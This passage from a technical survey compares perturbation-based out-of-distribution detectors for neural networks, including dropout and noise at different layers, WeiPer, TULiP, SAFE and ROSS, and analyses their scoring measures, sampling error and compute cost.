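Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability $r$ and divides the surviving features by $1-r$, which keeps their average unchanged. Unlike fixed noise, it disturbs large features more than small ones. The variance of each feature is $h_i^2\,r/(1-r)$, and because dropout treats the features independently, the variance of a logit with weights $w_i$ is

$$\text{Var}(z) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

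This follows from the definition of dropout. The score now differs between inputs, but it measures the size of their features, weighted by the squared weights, and doubling every feature quadruples the score.

In the example above, with $r = 0.5$, the variance of the cat logit is 65 for the cat photograph and 1.16 for the airplane. The familiar image looks 56 times as unstable because its features are larger. Feature size may still help detect OOD inputs, but the sum can be calculated exactly in one pass, so estimating it with random dropout is unnecessary.

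### Noise and dropout at a middle layer

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, perturbed earlier layers, with several nonlinear layers still to follow. Their networks predict a number, rather than a class, for every pixel. Their infer-noise method adds Gaussian noise to the activations of one layer, and infer-dropout applies dropout there, even if the network was trained without it. Both methods take the prediction from the unperturbed network, and run the layers after the perturbation several times to measure uncertainty by the variance of the outputs.

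These methods need access to the activations but don't need retraining or training data. The layers before the perturbation only need to run once. The main assumption is that outputs vary more where the network is more likely to be wrong. Mi and colleagues tested this on ordinary test images, so their results are about predicting errors, not detecting OOD inputs.

They argue that a perturbation must be "tolerable", meaning that it leaves the average output close to the truth. Let $Z$ be the perturbed output for one pixel and $Y$ the true value. The error of the average output is

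$$C = |\mathbb{E}[Z] - Y|$$

and a perturbation is more tolerable the smaller $C$ is. Their theorem then limits how often the perturbed output can be wrong by $t$ or more:

$$P(|Z - Y| \ge t) \le \frac{\text{Var}(Z)}{(t-C)^2} \quad \text{for } t > C$$

The proof takes two steps. If $Z$ is at least $t$ away from the truth, it must be at least $t - C$ away from its own average, by the triangle inequality. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, then gives the bound. (The proof printed in the appendix makes a mistake with complementary probabilities, but the theorem is correct.)

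Calculating $C$ requires the true value, so Mi and colleagues leave it out and use the variance alone. This ranks inputs in the same order as the bound only if $C$ is similar for all of them. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a wall as 2 metres, the estimate varies by about a centimetre under noise, and the wall is really 5 metres away. The variance is tiny, but $C$ is 3 metres, so the bound allows any error smaller than that. The theorem therefore gives no protection against stable but wrong predictions, which are the ones an OOD detector most needs to catch.

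Mi and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks. The first was super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp image from a low-resolution one. For this they used two networks, SRGAN and SRresnet, trained with different losses. The second was estimating the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. The table gives the correlation between an image's average variance and its average error, with each method at its best settings.

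| Method | Super-resolution, SRGAN | Super-resolution, SRresnet | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer-noise | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Infer-dropout | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Flipping or rotating the input | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| MC-dropout | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

MC-dropout (Monte Carlo dropout) is an older method that uses dropout at test time as well as in training. The best method differs between the columns, and noise that predicted errors well on SRGAN barely predicted them on SRresnet. Small differences between methods mean little on the super-resolution test set, Set 14, because it has only 14 images. Still, the results show that a perturbation that works on one network may not work on a similar one.

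For the depth task, Mi and colleagues used a published network whose only dropout layer came just before the last convolution. They attribute MC-dropout's poor correlation on this task to that position and expect that retraining with dropout in a middle layer would fix it. The dropout formula suggests that the position matters because, with only a linear layer left, the variance mostly reflects feature size.

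Dropout generally worked best in middle layers, where it raised the network's error least. Mi and colleagues attribute this to redundant features, which can make up for the dropped ones. For Gaussian noise, the layer mattered less than the strength of the noise. In depth estimation, using eight noise samples instead of two raised infer-noise's pixel-by-pixel correlation from 0.19 to 0.29.

Mi and colleagues do not recommend a perturbation for classifiers, because a classifier already outputs a probability for every class, and the entropy of those probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) takes a single pass. In an appendix, they compared how well entropy and MC-dropout correlated with the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-100 the correlations were 0.67 for entropy and 0.54 for MC-dropout, and entropy also correlated better on two tasks that classify every pixel of an image. The comparison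 favours entropy somewhat, because the entropy and the loss come from the same probabilities, and it doesn't include infer-noise or infer-dropout. Even so, any perturbation score on a classifier should at least beat the entropy of the unperturbed output.

### Noise outside the main ID directions

Adding noise in all directions disturbs the features that the classifier needs. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, restrict the perturbation to directions that ID inputs hardly use. They observed that ID representations vary mostly within a few directions, while OOD representations spread more into the rest. Their method, P-OCS, works on the penultimate layer:

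1. Collect the representations of ID inputs, subtract their mean $\mu$, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. These directions span the main ID subspace.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from a new input's representation and split the result into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it.
3. Leave the inside part alone and multiply the outside part by a random matrix $A$.
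4. Use the distance that the representation moves as the OOD score.

The matrix is $A = [(1-\varepsilon)I + \varepsilon Q]D$, where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), $D$ multiplies each coordinate by a random factor, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. P-OCS can repeat steps 3 and 4 and add up the distances, but Huang and colleagues found that one round was enough.

The score turns out to be a familiar quantity. Write $u$ for the coordinates of the outside part. The multiplication turns $u$ into $Au$ and changes nothing else, so the representation moves by

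$$\|Au - u\| = \|(A - I)u\|$$

To find the average of its square, assume that $Q$ is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection, that $D$ is independent of $Q$, and that all the entries of $D$ have the same distribution. (The paper does not specify the distribution of $D$.) The cross terms that contain $Q$ then average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(A-I)u\|^2 = c\,\|u\|^2$$

where $c$ is the same for every input. If $D$ is the identity, for example, $c = 2\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an outside part of length 2 gives an average squared movement of 0.08, and one of length 6 gives 0.72. The ratio is nine for any $\varepsilon$, because it is just the ratio of the squared lengths.

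By this argument, which is inferred from the update rule and is not a result from the paper, P-OCS is a distance score with added randomness. It measures how far a representation lies from the main ID subspace, and $\|u\|$ gives the same information without the noise. The score doesn't use the classifier's output, so it doesn't test whether the prediction is stable. This is also why it can work at the penultimate layer, where fixed noise fails.

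Huang and colleagues tested P-OCS at several depths of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The values are in percent.

| Source of the features | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Early convolution | 67.72 | 99.76 |
| First middle block | 64.16 | 99.29 |
| Second middle block | 87.52 | 98.34 |
| "Final block" | 82.82 | 98.57 |
| After global average pooling | 100.00 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that later features suit the method better. This is plausible, but the jump in the last row is hard to interpret. Its layer names match the standard PyTorch version of ConvNeXt, where the layer labelled "final block" is only about halfway through the network. Pooling is therefore not the only difference between the last two rows.

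Another reason to doubt the perfect score is that the paper reports an AUROC of 99.77% with zero rounds of perturbation. With no rounds, the detection score is a sum with no terms, so it is zero for every input and the AUROC should be 50%. The paper does not explain what score this row uses.

The FPR95 in the same row is 42.04%, which is incompatible with that AUROC. About 5% of ID inputs score above the FPR95 threshold, and 42.04% of OOD inputs score below it. Pairing any of these ID inputs with any of these OOD inputs gives a pair in the wrong order, and such pairs make up 2.1% of all ID-OOD pairs. The AUROC therefore can't exceed about 98%, unless the test set is very small.

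The paper is also a preprint, so it may not have been peer reviewed. A replication should check whether the ID images used to find the subspace were also used for testing. If there are fewer of these images than feature dimensions, the subspace can contain all of them exactly, and any other image, even an ordinary ID one, would stand out. The replication should also check whether the two image collections differ in irrelevant ways, such as file format or cropping.

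ViM, an older detector, uses the length of the same part outside the main subspace. On the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, its AUROC for ImageNet-1K was 92.7% on far-OOD inputs but only 72.1% on near-OOD inputs. These results suggest that distance from the main subspace is a useful signal, but they give no reason to expect it to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs perfectly.

### Perturbing the weights

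Noise on the weights avoids the tie at the last layer without moving the perturbation further back. If $\eta$ is added to the weights of one class, its logit changes by $\eta \cdot h$, which depends on the input. Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, perturb only the final layer in this way. For each class they draw a random direction and scale it to a fixed multiple $\delta$ of the length of that class's weight vector:

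$$\tilde{w} = w + \delta\,\|w\|\,\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|}$$

WeiPer makes many noisy versions of the final layer, and each version produces its own logits. The simplest WeiPer score averages the confidence over all the versions. The encoder runs only once, so the extra passes take little compute, though storing the extra logits takes memory.

The spread of these noisy logits would not be a good score, because for a representation with $K$ features the variance of a logit is $\delta^2\|w\|^2\|h\|^2/K$, which depends on the input only through the feature norm $\|h\|$. WeiPer instead averages a nonlinear function of the noisy logits, and this average also depends on the unperturbed logits.

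Granz and colleagues motivate the method by showing that ID and OOD inputs can overlap less along a slightly tilted weight vector than along the original one. Their strongest score, WeiPer+KLD, compares the distribution of an input's activations and noisy logits with the average over the training set. It reaches 90.5% AUROC on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, but only 69.6% when completely random directions replace the perturbed weights, so the perturbed weights need to stay near the class directions.

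Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, perturb all the weights in the network. Their theory asks how different the trained network's output could have been if something had disturbed the network before training finished. Inputs whose output could have changed a lot are those that the training data constrained poorly. The derivation treats training as linear in the weights, which is only an approximation for real networks. TULiP estimates the answer without any retraining:

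1. Add small Gaussian noise to every weight, record the logits, and repeat this ten times. Average the squared distance from the original logits.
2. Move the weights slightly further in the direction that training moved them, and record how far the logits move. Subtract a multiple of this distance from the result of step 1, and add a constant estimated from ID images.
3. Stretch or shrink the ten noisy outputs around the original output so that their spread matches the result of step 2.
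4. Average the ten sets of softmax probabilities and use the entropy of the average as the OOD score.

Step 1 alone measures only the sensitivity of the logits, and it barely works as an OOD score. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that logit gradients with respect to the weights were only slightly larger for OOD inputs, so AUROC was a little above 50%. Subtracting the movement in step 2 raised AUROC by more than 15 points on far-OOD inputs. A direction connected to training was therefore much more informative than random noise about where an input came from.

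This may be because step 2 mostly uses the size of the logits. The true starting weights are unknown, so TULiP uses their expected value, which is typically zero. Moving the weights further from zero multiplies most of them by a common factor, about 1.04 at the recommended settings. In a simplified ReLU network without biases, this would also multiply all the logits by a common factor, so the logits would change most for inputs with large logits. The paper does not test this explanation, but replacing step 2 with the length of the logit vector would do so.

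The WeiPer and TULiP papers used the same trained networks from the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, so their results are comparable. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| WeiPer with MSP | 89.0 | 91.4 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 89.3 |
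| Entropy | 88.1 | 90.8 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| TULiP with entropy | 89.4 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

Perturbing the weights improved the underlying score in every column, usually by one or two points and at most by about four. This is more consistent than the pixel search in PRO, which made confidence worse on some networks. But nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no perturbation, still leads in four of the six columns. Part of the improvement may also come from tuning. Both teams tuned settings on the benchmark's validation data, which includes some OOD images, whereas MSP and entropy have nothing to tune.

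The benefits also depend on the measure and the network. TULiP's FPR95 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 was 56.2%, slightly worse than the 54.8% for plain entropy. WeiPer+KLD did best of the methods compared on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but did worse than several distance-based detectors with a vision transformer. Granz and colleagues suspect the transformer's penultimate layer is too narrow, since it has fewer features than there are classes.

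TULiP needs a full pass through the network for each noisy copy. It took about 11 minutes to evaluate the ImageNet-1K benchmark, compared with just over three minutes for the energy score.

### Picking layers for their sensitivity

None of the methods so far shows which layer is best. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues propose a rule for choosing layers based on the network's design. They work on object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. The OOD detector has to flag boxes around objects of unknown classes.

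Their rule selects convolutions that sit on a residual connection (a path that carries a layer's input past it) and are immediately followed by batch normalisation. Earlier research found that residual connections help a network keep the representations of different inputs distinct, which counters feature collapse. It also found that batch normalisation can produce unusually large activations on OOD inputs, because its stored statistics come from ID data. Four layers in a ResNet-50 meet both conditions.

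SAFE uses perturbations only to train the detector. Wilson and colleagues altered the pixels of training images with a single adversarial step and collected each object's features before and after. They then trained a small network to distinguish the altered features from the clean ones. For a new image, SAFE extracts the features at the four layers once, and the small network computes the score from them. This is not strictly a sensitivity score, because SAFE never measures how a new input responds to perturbation.

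The table compares sets of layers in a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of labelled images of everyday objects. The OOD images come from OpenImages and MS-COCO, and all values are in percent.

| Layers | OpenImages, AUROC | OpenImages, FPR95 | MS-COCO, AUROC | MS-COCO, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random layers | 68.8 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 83.9 |
| The four SAFE layers | 92.3 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 47.4 |
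| Twelve other residual layers | 91.3 | 24.8 | 81.9 | 48.5 |
| All 60 layers | 89.9 | 26.7 | 81.3 | 48.6 |

The choice of layers matters, since four random layers did far worse than the four chosen ones. The specific rule for choosing them has less support, because the other residual layers performed almost as well on OpenImages and had a higher AUROC on MS-COCO. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the residual connections. The experiment shows which layers are worth reading, but the best layer to perturb could be different. The SAFE layers are still a reasonable place to start looking for a layer to add noise to.

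### Setting the size of the perturbation

The size of the perturbation matters less when it is very small. If the noise is too weak to switch any ReLU on or off, the rest of the network responds linearly. Doubling the size of the noise then quadruples the output variance for every input, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Much larger noise destroys the representation and makes the output meaningless even for ID inputs.

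Mi and colleagues found the best correlations at settings where the network's error stayed low after the perturbation. Wilson and colleagues found that SAFE performed best at intermediate strengths. Their small network couldn't recognise very weak alterations, and very strong ones erased too much of the image. Step sizes between 4 and 8 worked well for a ResNet-50 on all their datasets, but they used a step of 1 for RegNetX. For TULiP, Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest checking the outputs, since predictions close to random guessing often mean the noise is too strong.

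The effect of noise on the output is a better measure of its strength than the length of the noise vector. WeiPer worked best with noise two to four times as long as the weight vector, but such noise changes the logits less than its length suggests, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given vector. By the variance formula above, with 512 features and $\delta = 4$, the noise typically moves a logit by $4/\sqrt{512}$, or about 18%, of the largest value the logit could have given the lengths of the weight and feature vectors.

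We also have to choose whether noise on a representation has a fixed size or one proportional to the feature norm. If the remaining layers are linear or ReLU layers without biases, doubling the representation doubles the logits but leaves their slope unchanged. In this invented example, two inputs have the same feature direction, but one has twice the norm of the other, and each unit of noise moves the top logit's lead by 0.5.

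| | Feature norm 10, lead 8 | Feature norm 5, lead 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of length 1: change in lead | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise of length 1: change as a share of the lead | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Noise of 10% of the norm: change in lead | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Noise of 10% of the norm: change as a share of the lead | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The two inputs differ only in feature norm, so a score that ignores the norm should rate them equally. This happens when fixed noise is paired with the raw change, or proportional noise with the relative change. Fixed noise with the relative change makes the input with the smaller norm seem more fragile, while proportional noise with the raw change makes the one with the larger norm seem more fragile. Biases make these statements approximate in a real network.

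At the penultimate layer, proportional noise breaks the tie that makes fixed noise useless, but only by bringing in the feature norm. If the noise has length $s\|h\|$ and a random direction, the variance of class $k$'s logit is

$$\text{Var}(z_k) = \frac{s^2\,\|h\|^2\,\|w_k\|^2}{K}$$

This is the variance that WeiPer's noise produces, with $s$ in place of $\delta$. A good AUROC from such a score would show only that the feature norm differs between ID and OOD inputs.

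Normalisation layers complicate the choice. Many transformers, including language models, rescale the representation to a standard size before the next layer processes it. Noise of a fixed size added just before this step disturbs short vectors more than long ones, so its effective size depends on the input.

These results suggest a way to set the size with ID data alone. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so the same $\sigma$ may be harmless in one layer and destructive in another. It is fairer to compare layers at equal damage:

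1. At each candidate layer, add noise of increasing size and record the classifier's accuracy on held-out ID inputs.
2. For each layer, choose the size at which accuracy has fallen by the same small amount, such as one percentage point.
3. Compute the score at that size, at half of it and at twice it, and compare how the three versions rank the inputs.

If the ranking changes a lot between the three noise sizes, a good result at one of them may be an accident of tuning. If it hardly changes, the noise may still be in the range where the network responds linearly, and calculating the local slope once could replace the random samples.

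## Choosing how to measure the response

After a classifier has run with and without a perturbation, the detector must reduce two sets of logits, or many if the noise is random, to one number that measures the response. At least eight measures are common. They can rank the responses of two inputs differently because each discards different information.

### Comparing one pair of outputs

Let $z$ be the logits before the perturbation, $z'$ the logits after it, and $c$ the classifier's original prediction. Four measures need only these two outputs:

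- The signed shift of the predicted class's logit is $z'_c - z_c$. Chhetri and colleagues use it as their OOD score. It ignores every other class, so it can't show whether a rival rose by more.
- The length of the logit change is $\|z' - z\|$. It counts all classes but ignores whether the change helped or hurt the prediction.
- The change in margin is $(z'_c - z'_r) - (z_c - z_r)$, where $r$ is the original runner-up. It ignores the remaining classes, so a third class could overtake both unnoticed.
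- The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two softmax outputs is $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/p'_k)$. It ignores most changes among classes that stay unlikely, and it tends to be small for confident inputs because softmax saturates.

The signed shift in the logit suits perturbations along a direction with a known meaning. Small random noise raises the logit about as often as it lowers it, so the average signed shift is close to zero however sensitive the network is. The margin has to be measured between the same two classes before and after the perturbation. If the code picks the top two classes again afterward, a class that goes from 3 ahead of the runner-up to 3 behind it shows no change in margin.

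Suppose an input starts with logits of 5, 2 and 1. The table shows four invented responses.

| Logits after | Shift of predicted class | Length of change | Change in margin | KL divergence | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2 | +1 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5, 4, 1 | 0 | 2.00 | −2 | 0.17 | No |
| 3, 2, 1 | −2 | 2.00 | −2 | 0.21 | No |
| 3, 4, 1 | −2 | 2.83 | −4 | 1.06 | Yes |

In the first row, the perturbation adds 1 to every logit. The first two measures register a change, although the softmax probabilities stay the same and the prediction is as secure as before. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change removes this constant from the length measure. Removing it isn't always desirable, because the overall level of the logits can help detect OOD inputs, and the energy score uses it for this purpose. But a change in that level isn't evidence that the prediction is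 unstable.

Multiplying all logits by a constant affects more of the measures, leaving only the new label unchanged. If we double the logits both before and after the perturbation, the first three measures double. KL divergence falls from 0.21 to 0.13 in the third row but rises from 1.06 to 2.11 in the fourth.

Multiplying every input's logits by the same factor does not change how the inputs rank by the logit measures, but it can change how they rank by KL divergence. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues similarly that, among scores computed without perturbations, a margin-based score remains reliable at any temperature, while a softmax score loses information at high temperatures.

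Thresholds on the raw values don't carry over from one network to another. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) reports the average Jacobian norm for three digit classifiers, all with a test accuracy of about 99%. The norm was 32.9 with no regularisation, 4.6 with ordinary weight decay and 1.1 with a penalty on the norm itself.

### Repeating the noise

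With random noise, the network produces a different output on each of $K$ runs. The variance of the predicted class's logit is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(z_c^{(i)} - \bar{z}_c\big)^2$$

where $\bar{z}_c$ is the average over the runs. This measure ignores any shift that all the runs share. If every noisy copy lowers the logit by exactly 3, the variance is zero. The average squared distance from the unperturbed logit would be 9, because it adds the squared average shift to the spread.

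We can also count how often the label changes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k z_k^{(i)} \ne c\big]$$

This share ignores everything short of a new label, so a margin that shrinks from 5 to 0.1 counts the same as one that never moves. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, study its complement, the probability that the label survives Gaussian noise on the input. If the network is roughly linear nearby and has two classes, that probability is

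$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s\,\|\nabla m\|}\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. A margin of 4 with a gradient of length 2 and $s = 1$ gives $\Phi(2)$, so about 2.3% of the noisy copies change label. Doubling the logits doubles both margin and gradient and leaves the share unchanged. The ratio is closely related to Gursoy and Mansard's estimate of how large a push would erase the top class's lead.

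Familiar inputs can also have fragile labels. Among ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Han and colleagues found that the least robust ones tended to show objects similar in colour to their background. A ResNet-18 was also much more robust on frogs than on airplanes, so a single threshold on this share would flag more ordinary airplanes than frogs.

The last measure based on many outputs is the lowest score found in a neighbourhood, $\min_\delta g(x+\delta)$, which Chen and colleagues approximate with a gradient search in PRO. This minimum doesn't show how much of the neighbourhood has low scores. An input with wrong labels in 1% of its neighbourhood can get the same minimum as one with wrong labels in 99%, although random noise would rarely give the first a wrong label.

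### From random noise to the Jacobian

The Jacobian norm measures the local slope without random samples. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the layer that receives the noise. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the outputs change by approximately $J\delta$, and the squared length of this change is

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j J_{ij}\delta_j\Big)^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,l} J_{ij}J_{il}\,\delta_j\delta_l$$

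If the noise is independent in each coordinate, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_l]$ is $s^2$ when $j = l$ and zero otherwise. Only the squared entries survive:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = s^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = s^2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

Novak and colleagues give this derivation for Gaussian noise, but the noise doesn't need to be Gaussian. In the cat-dog classifier with logits $2h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2$, the squared entries of $J$ sum to 6, so noise with $s = 0.1$ produces an average squared change of 0.06.

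The average change is zero in this linear range, so the squared Jacobian norm, the total variance of the logits, and the average squared length of the logit change all rank inputs identically. The choice between them depends mainly on how much compute each needs. The Jacobian norms of the logits and of the probabilities can still rank inputs differently. Novak and colleagues used the probabilities because the logit version predicted test performance less well, but that doesn't show which is better for OOD detection.

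The Jacobian norm also doesn't show how the sensitivity is distributed, because one very steep direction can give the same norm as many mild ones. *DUO* (2026), which uses an image-generating diffusion model instead of a classifier, keeps more of this information. It moves the input a small distance forwards and backwards along each of several random directions and divides the difference in internal activations by the distance between the two points. It then sums the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these responses, which correspond to the directions in which the activations respond most.

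Gu and colleagues use the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features, which is one row of the Jacobian, to choose which features to erase or alter. They do not use the gradient itself as a score.

### When the identity breaks down

The identity is exact only while the network stays linear, which in a ReLU network means that the noise must not switch any unit on or off. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured how far inputs lie from the nearest such switch in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. The average distance, multiplied by the number of units, was roughly between 0.4 and 1.5.

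For 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Noise with $s = 0.01$ in each pixel would cross a boundary 0.004 away in about a third of samples, and many other boundaries are nearby. One crossing usually changes the slope only slightly, so the approximation should worsen gradually as the noise grows.

Larger noise can make the Jacobian misleading. A ReLU unit with an input of −0.1 outputs zero and has a slope of zero, so the Jacobian predicts no response. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on that input would switch the unit on in about 46% of samples. For probabilities, the identity must fail once the noise is large enough, because the squared distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2.

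The linear approximation may fail at different noise sizes for ID and OOD inputs. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, found that the boundaries between linear regions tend to move away from the training points during training, which would let the approximation hold at larger noise sizes for familiar inputs. Hanin and Rolnick, however, found that training images, test images and random points were at similar distances from the nearest boundary. The safest check is to halve the noise size $s$ on samples of both kinds. If the output variance doesn't fall to about a quarter of its previous value, the noise is outside the linear range.

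### Sampling error

A variance from a few noisy runs is a rough estimate. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the sample variance from $K$ runs, multiplied by $K-1$ and divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean $K-1$ and variance $2(K-1)$, so the relative standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}{K-1} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

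If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from $K$ independent runs has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 53% for $K = 8$ and 25% for $K = 32$. Reducing it to 10% takes about 200 runs. If one input has twice the true variance of another, eight independent runs for each put them in the wrong order about 19% of the time, and 32 runs about 3% of the time. Using the same noise vectors for every input can make the ranking more reliable, because the inputs then share part of the error.

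Counting label changes often takes far more samples than using the margin. If noise changes the label 1% of the time, 32 runs will show no change for about 72% of such inputs, so they get the same score as perfectly stable ones. Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 samples per image for the measured share of label changes to settle. Their alternative, which averages the margin and its gradient over noisy copies and uses a linear approximation, settled after about five samples. On a GPU, 50 images took almost 20 minutes by counting and six seconds with the approximation.

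### Cost in forward and backward passes

A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, according to Han and colleagues. The exact Jacobian norm of the logits needs one backward pass per class. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random unit vector $v$ with one entry for each of the $C$ classes and using

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|^2$$

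Each random vector takes one backward pass. The variance of a single estimate is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$ times the squared true value. For ten classes, the standard error can therefore reach 122% of the true value with one vector and 31% with 16. One formula in the paper leaves out the factor $C$, but omitting it doesn't change how inputs rank.

Hoffman and colleagues needed only one vector because they used the estimate during training, where errors average out over a batch of images, but there is no batch to average over when scoring a single input.

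The table gives all compute as the equivalent number of forward passes, not counting the one that makes the original prediction. If the noise is added at a hidden layer, only the layers after it have to run again.

| Method | Extra passes | Cost, 10 classes | Cost, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed perturbation | 1 forward | 1 | 1 |
| Variance or label changes, 32 runs | 32 forward | 32 | 32 |
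| Exact Jacobian norm | 1 backward per class | 20 | 2,000 |
| Jacobian norm, 16 random vectors | 16 backward | 32 | 32 |
| Lowest score, seven gradient steps | 7 forward, 7 backward | 21 | 21 |

The exact Jacobian has no sampling error, and with ten classes it takes less compute than 32 noisy runs. It takes far too much compute for most uses when there are 1,000 classes.

### ROSS: combining a median with a stability bonus

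Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, combine the level of a score under noise with its spread. Their detector, ROSS, was a Findings poster at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, where Stoica and colleagues presented it. ROSS uses scores where higher means ID, and it perturbs pixels:

1. Make 25 copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and compute an ordinary OOD score for each copy.
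2. Take the median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$.
3. Take the median absolute deviation (MAD), $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$.
4. Compare $S_{\text{med}}$ with a gate, $S_{95}$, that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, and give a bonus for stability only above the gate.

The full formula is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

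where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, 0.05 in the main experiments. Suppose the gate is at 0.5. An image with a median of 0.7 and a MAD of 0.01 gets $0.5 + 0.2 \times 6 = 1.7$. With a MAD of 0.1, it would get only 0.8. An image with a median of 0.4 keeps its score of 0.4 however stable it is. The gate is there because some far-OOD images have scores that are low but very stable.

The idea of using the median comes from *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which used it to protect object detectors from deliberately altered images. A few extreme values can shift an average far more than a median. For noisy scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.10, the average is 0.75 and the median is 0.91. The MAD is only 0.01, so it doesn't reflect the one copy in five on which the score collapsed. The MAD is therefore the wrong measure if rare collapses are what separate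 OOD inputs from ID ones.

Chiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If an attacker moves the input by less than a distance $\epsilon$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the noisy scores around the original input:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. When $\epsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. But the guarantee is weak for the attacks in the ROSS experiments. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR image by 2/255 moves it by about 0.43, more than four times the noise level of 0.1 if both use the same pixel scale. The percentiles then cover almost the whole range of scores, so the evidence for ROSS's robustness to these attacks is experimental.

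### What the stability term adds

The table compares the median alone, the MAD alone, and ROSS for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with results averaged over six OOD datasets. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent. One of the base scores, fDBD, estimates how far an input is from the decision boundaries.

| Base score | Median alone | MAD alone | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.25 / 84.25 | 43.98 / 82.28 | 43.98 / 84.19 |
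| Energy | 53.10 / 87.49 | 56.91 / 83.06 | 45.95 / 84.42 |
| GEN | 53.79 / 83.73 | 60.64 / 70.45 | 45.77 / 84.72 |
| fDBD | 40.11 / 86.79 | 47.92 / 75.60 | 40.31 / 86.64 |

ROSS clearly beats the median only for GEN, the score in the paper's main comparison. The median alone has a slightly higher AUROC for MSP and fDBD, and its AUROC is three points higher for energy. It also has a lower FPR95 for fDBD.

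ROSS should have the same FPR95 as the median if the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. That threshold is the same as the gate, and the bonus only raises the scores of images already above the gate, so it can't move any image across the threshold. This follows from the formula and is not a result from the paper. The paper nevertheless reports FPR95 gains, which would make sense if the evaluation treats OOD inputs as the positives, as OpenOOD v1.5 does, or if the gate did not match the test data.

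On harder problems, the stability term has the wrong sign. With GEN as the base score, the MAD alone had an average AUROC of 34.35% for CIFAR-100 and 38.44% for ImageNet, so ID images were usually less stable than OOD images. For MNIST digits shown to the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC was 18.15%, so treating stability as a sign of an OOD input would give 81.85%, better than the median's 71.92%. The digits' stability agrees with the earlier evidence that CIFAR-100 networks respond weakly to digits. ROSS's average AUROC stayed within 0.03 points of the median's on both problems, so the stability term made almost no difference.

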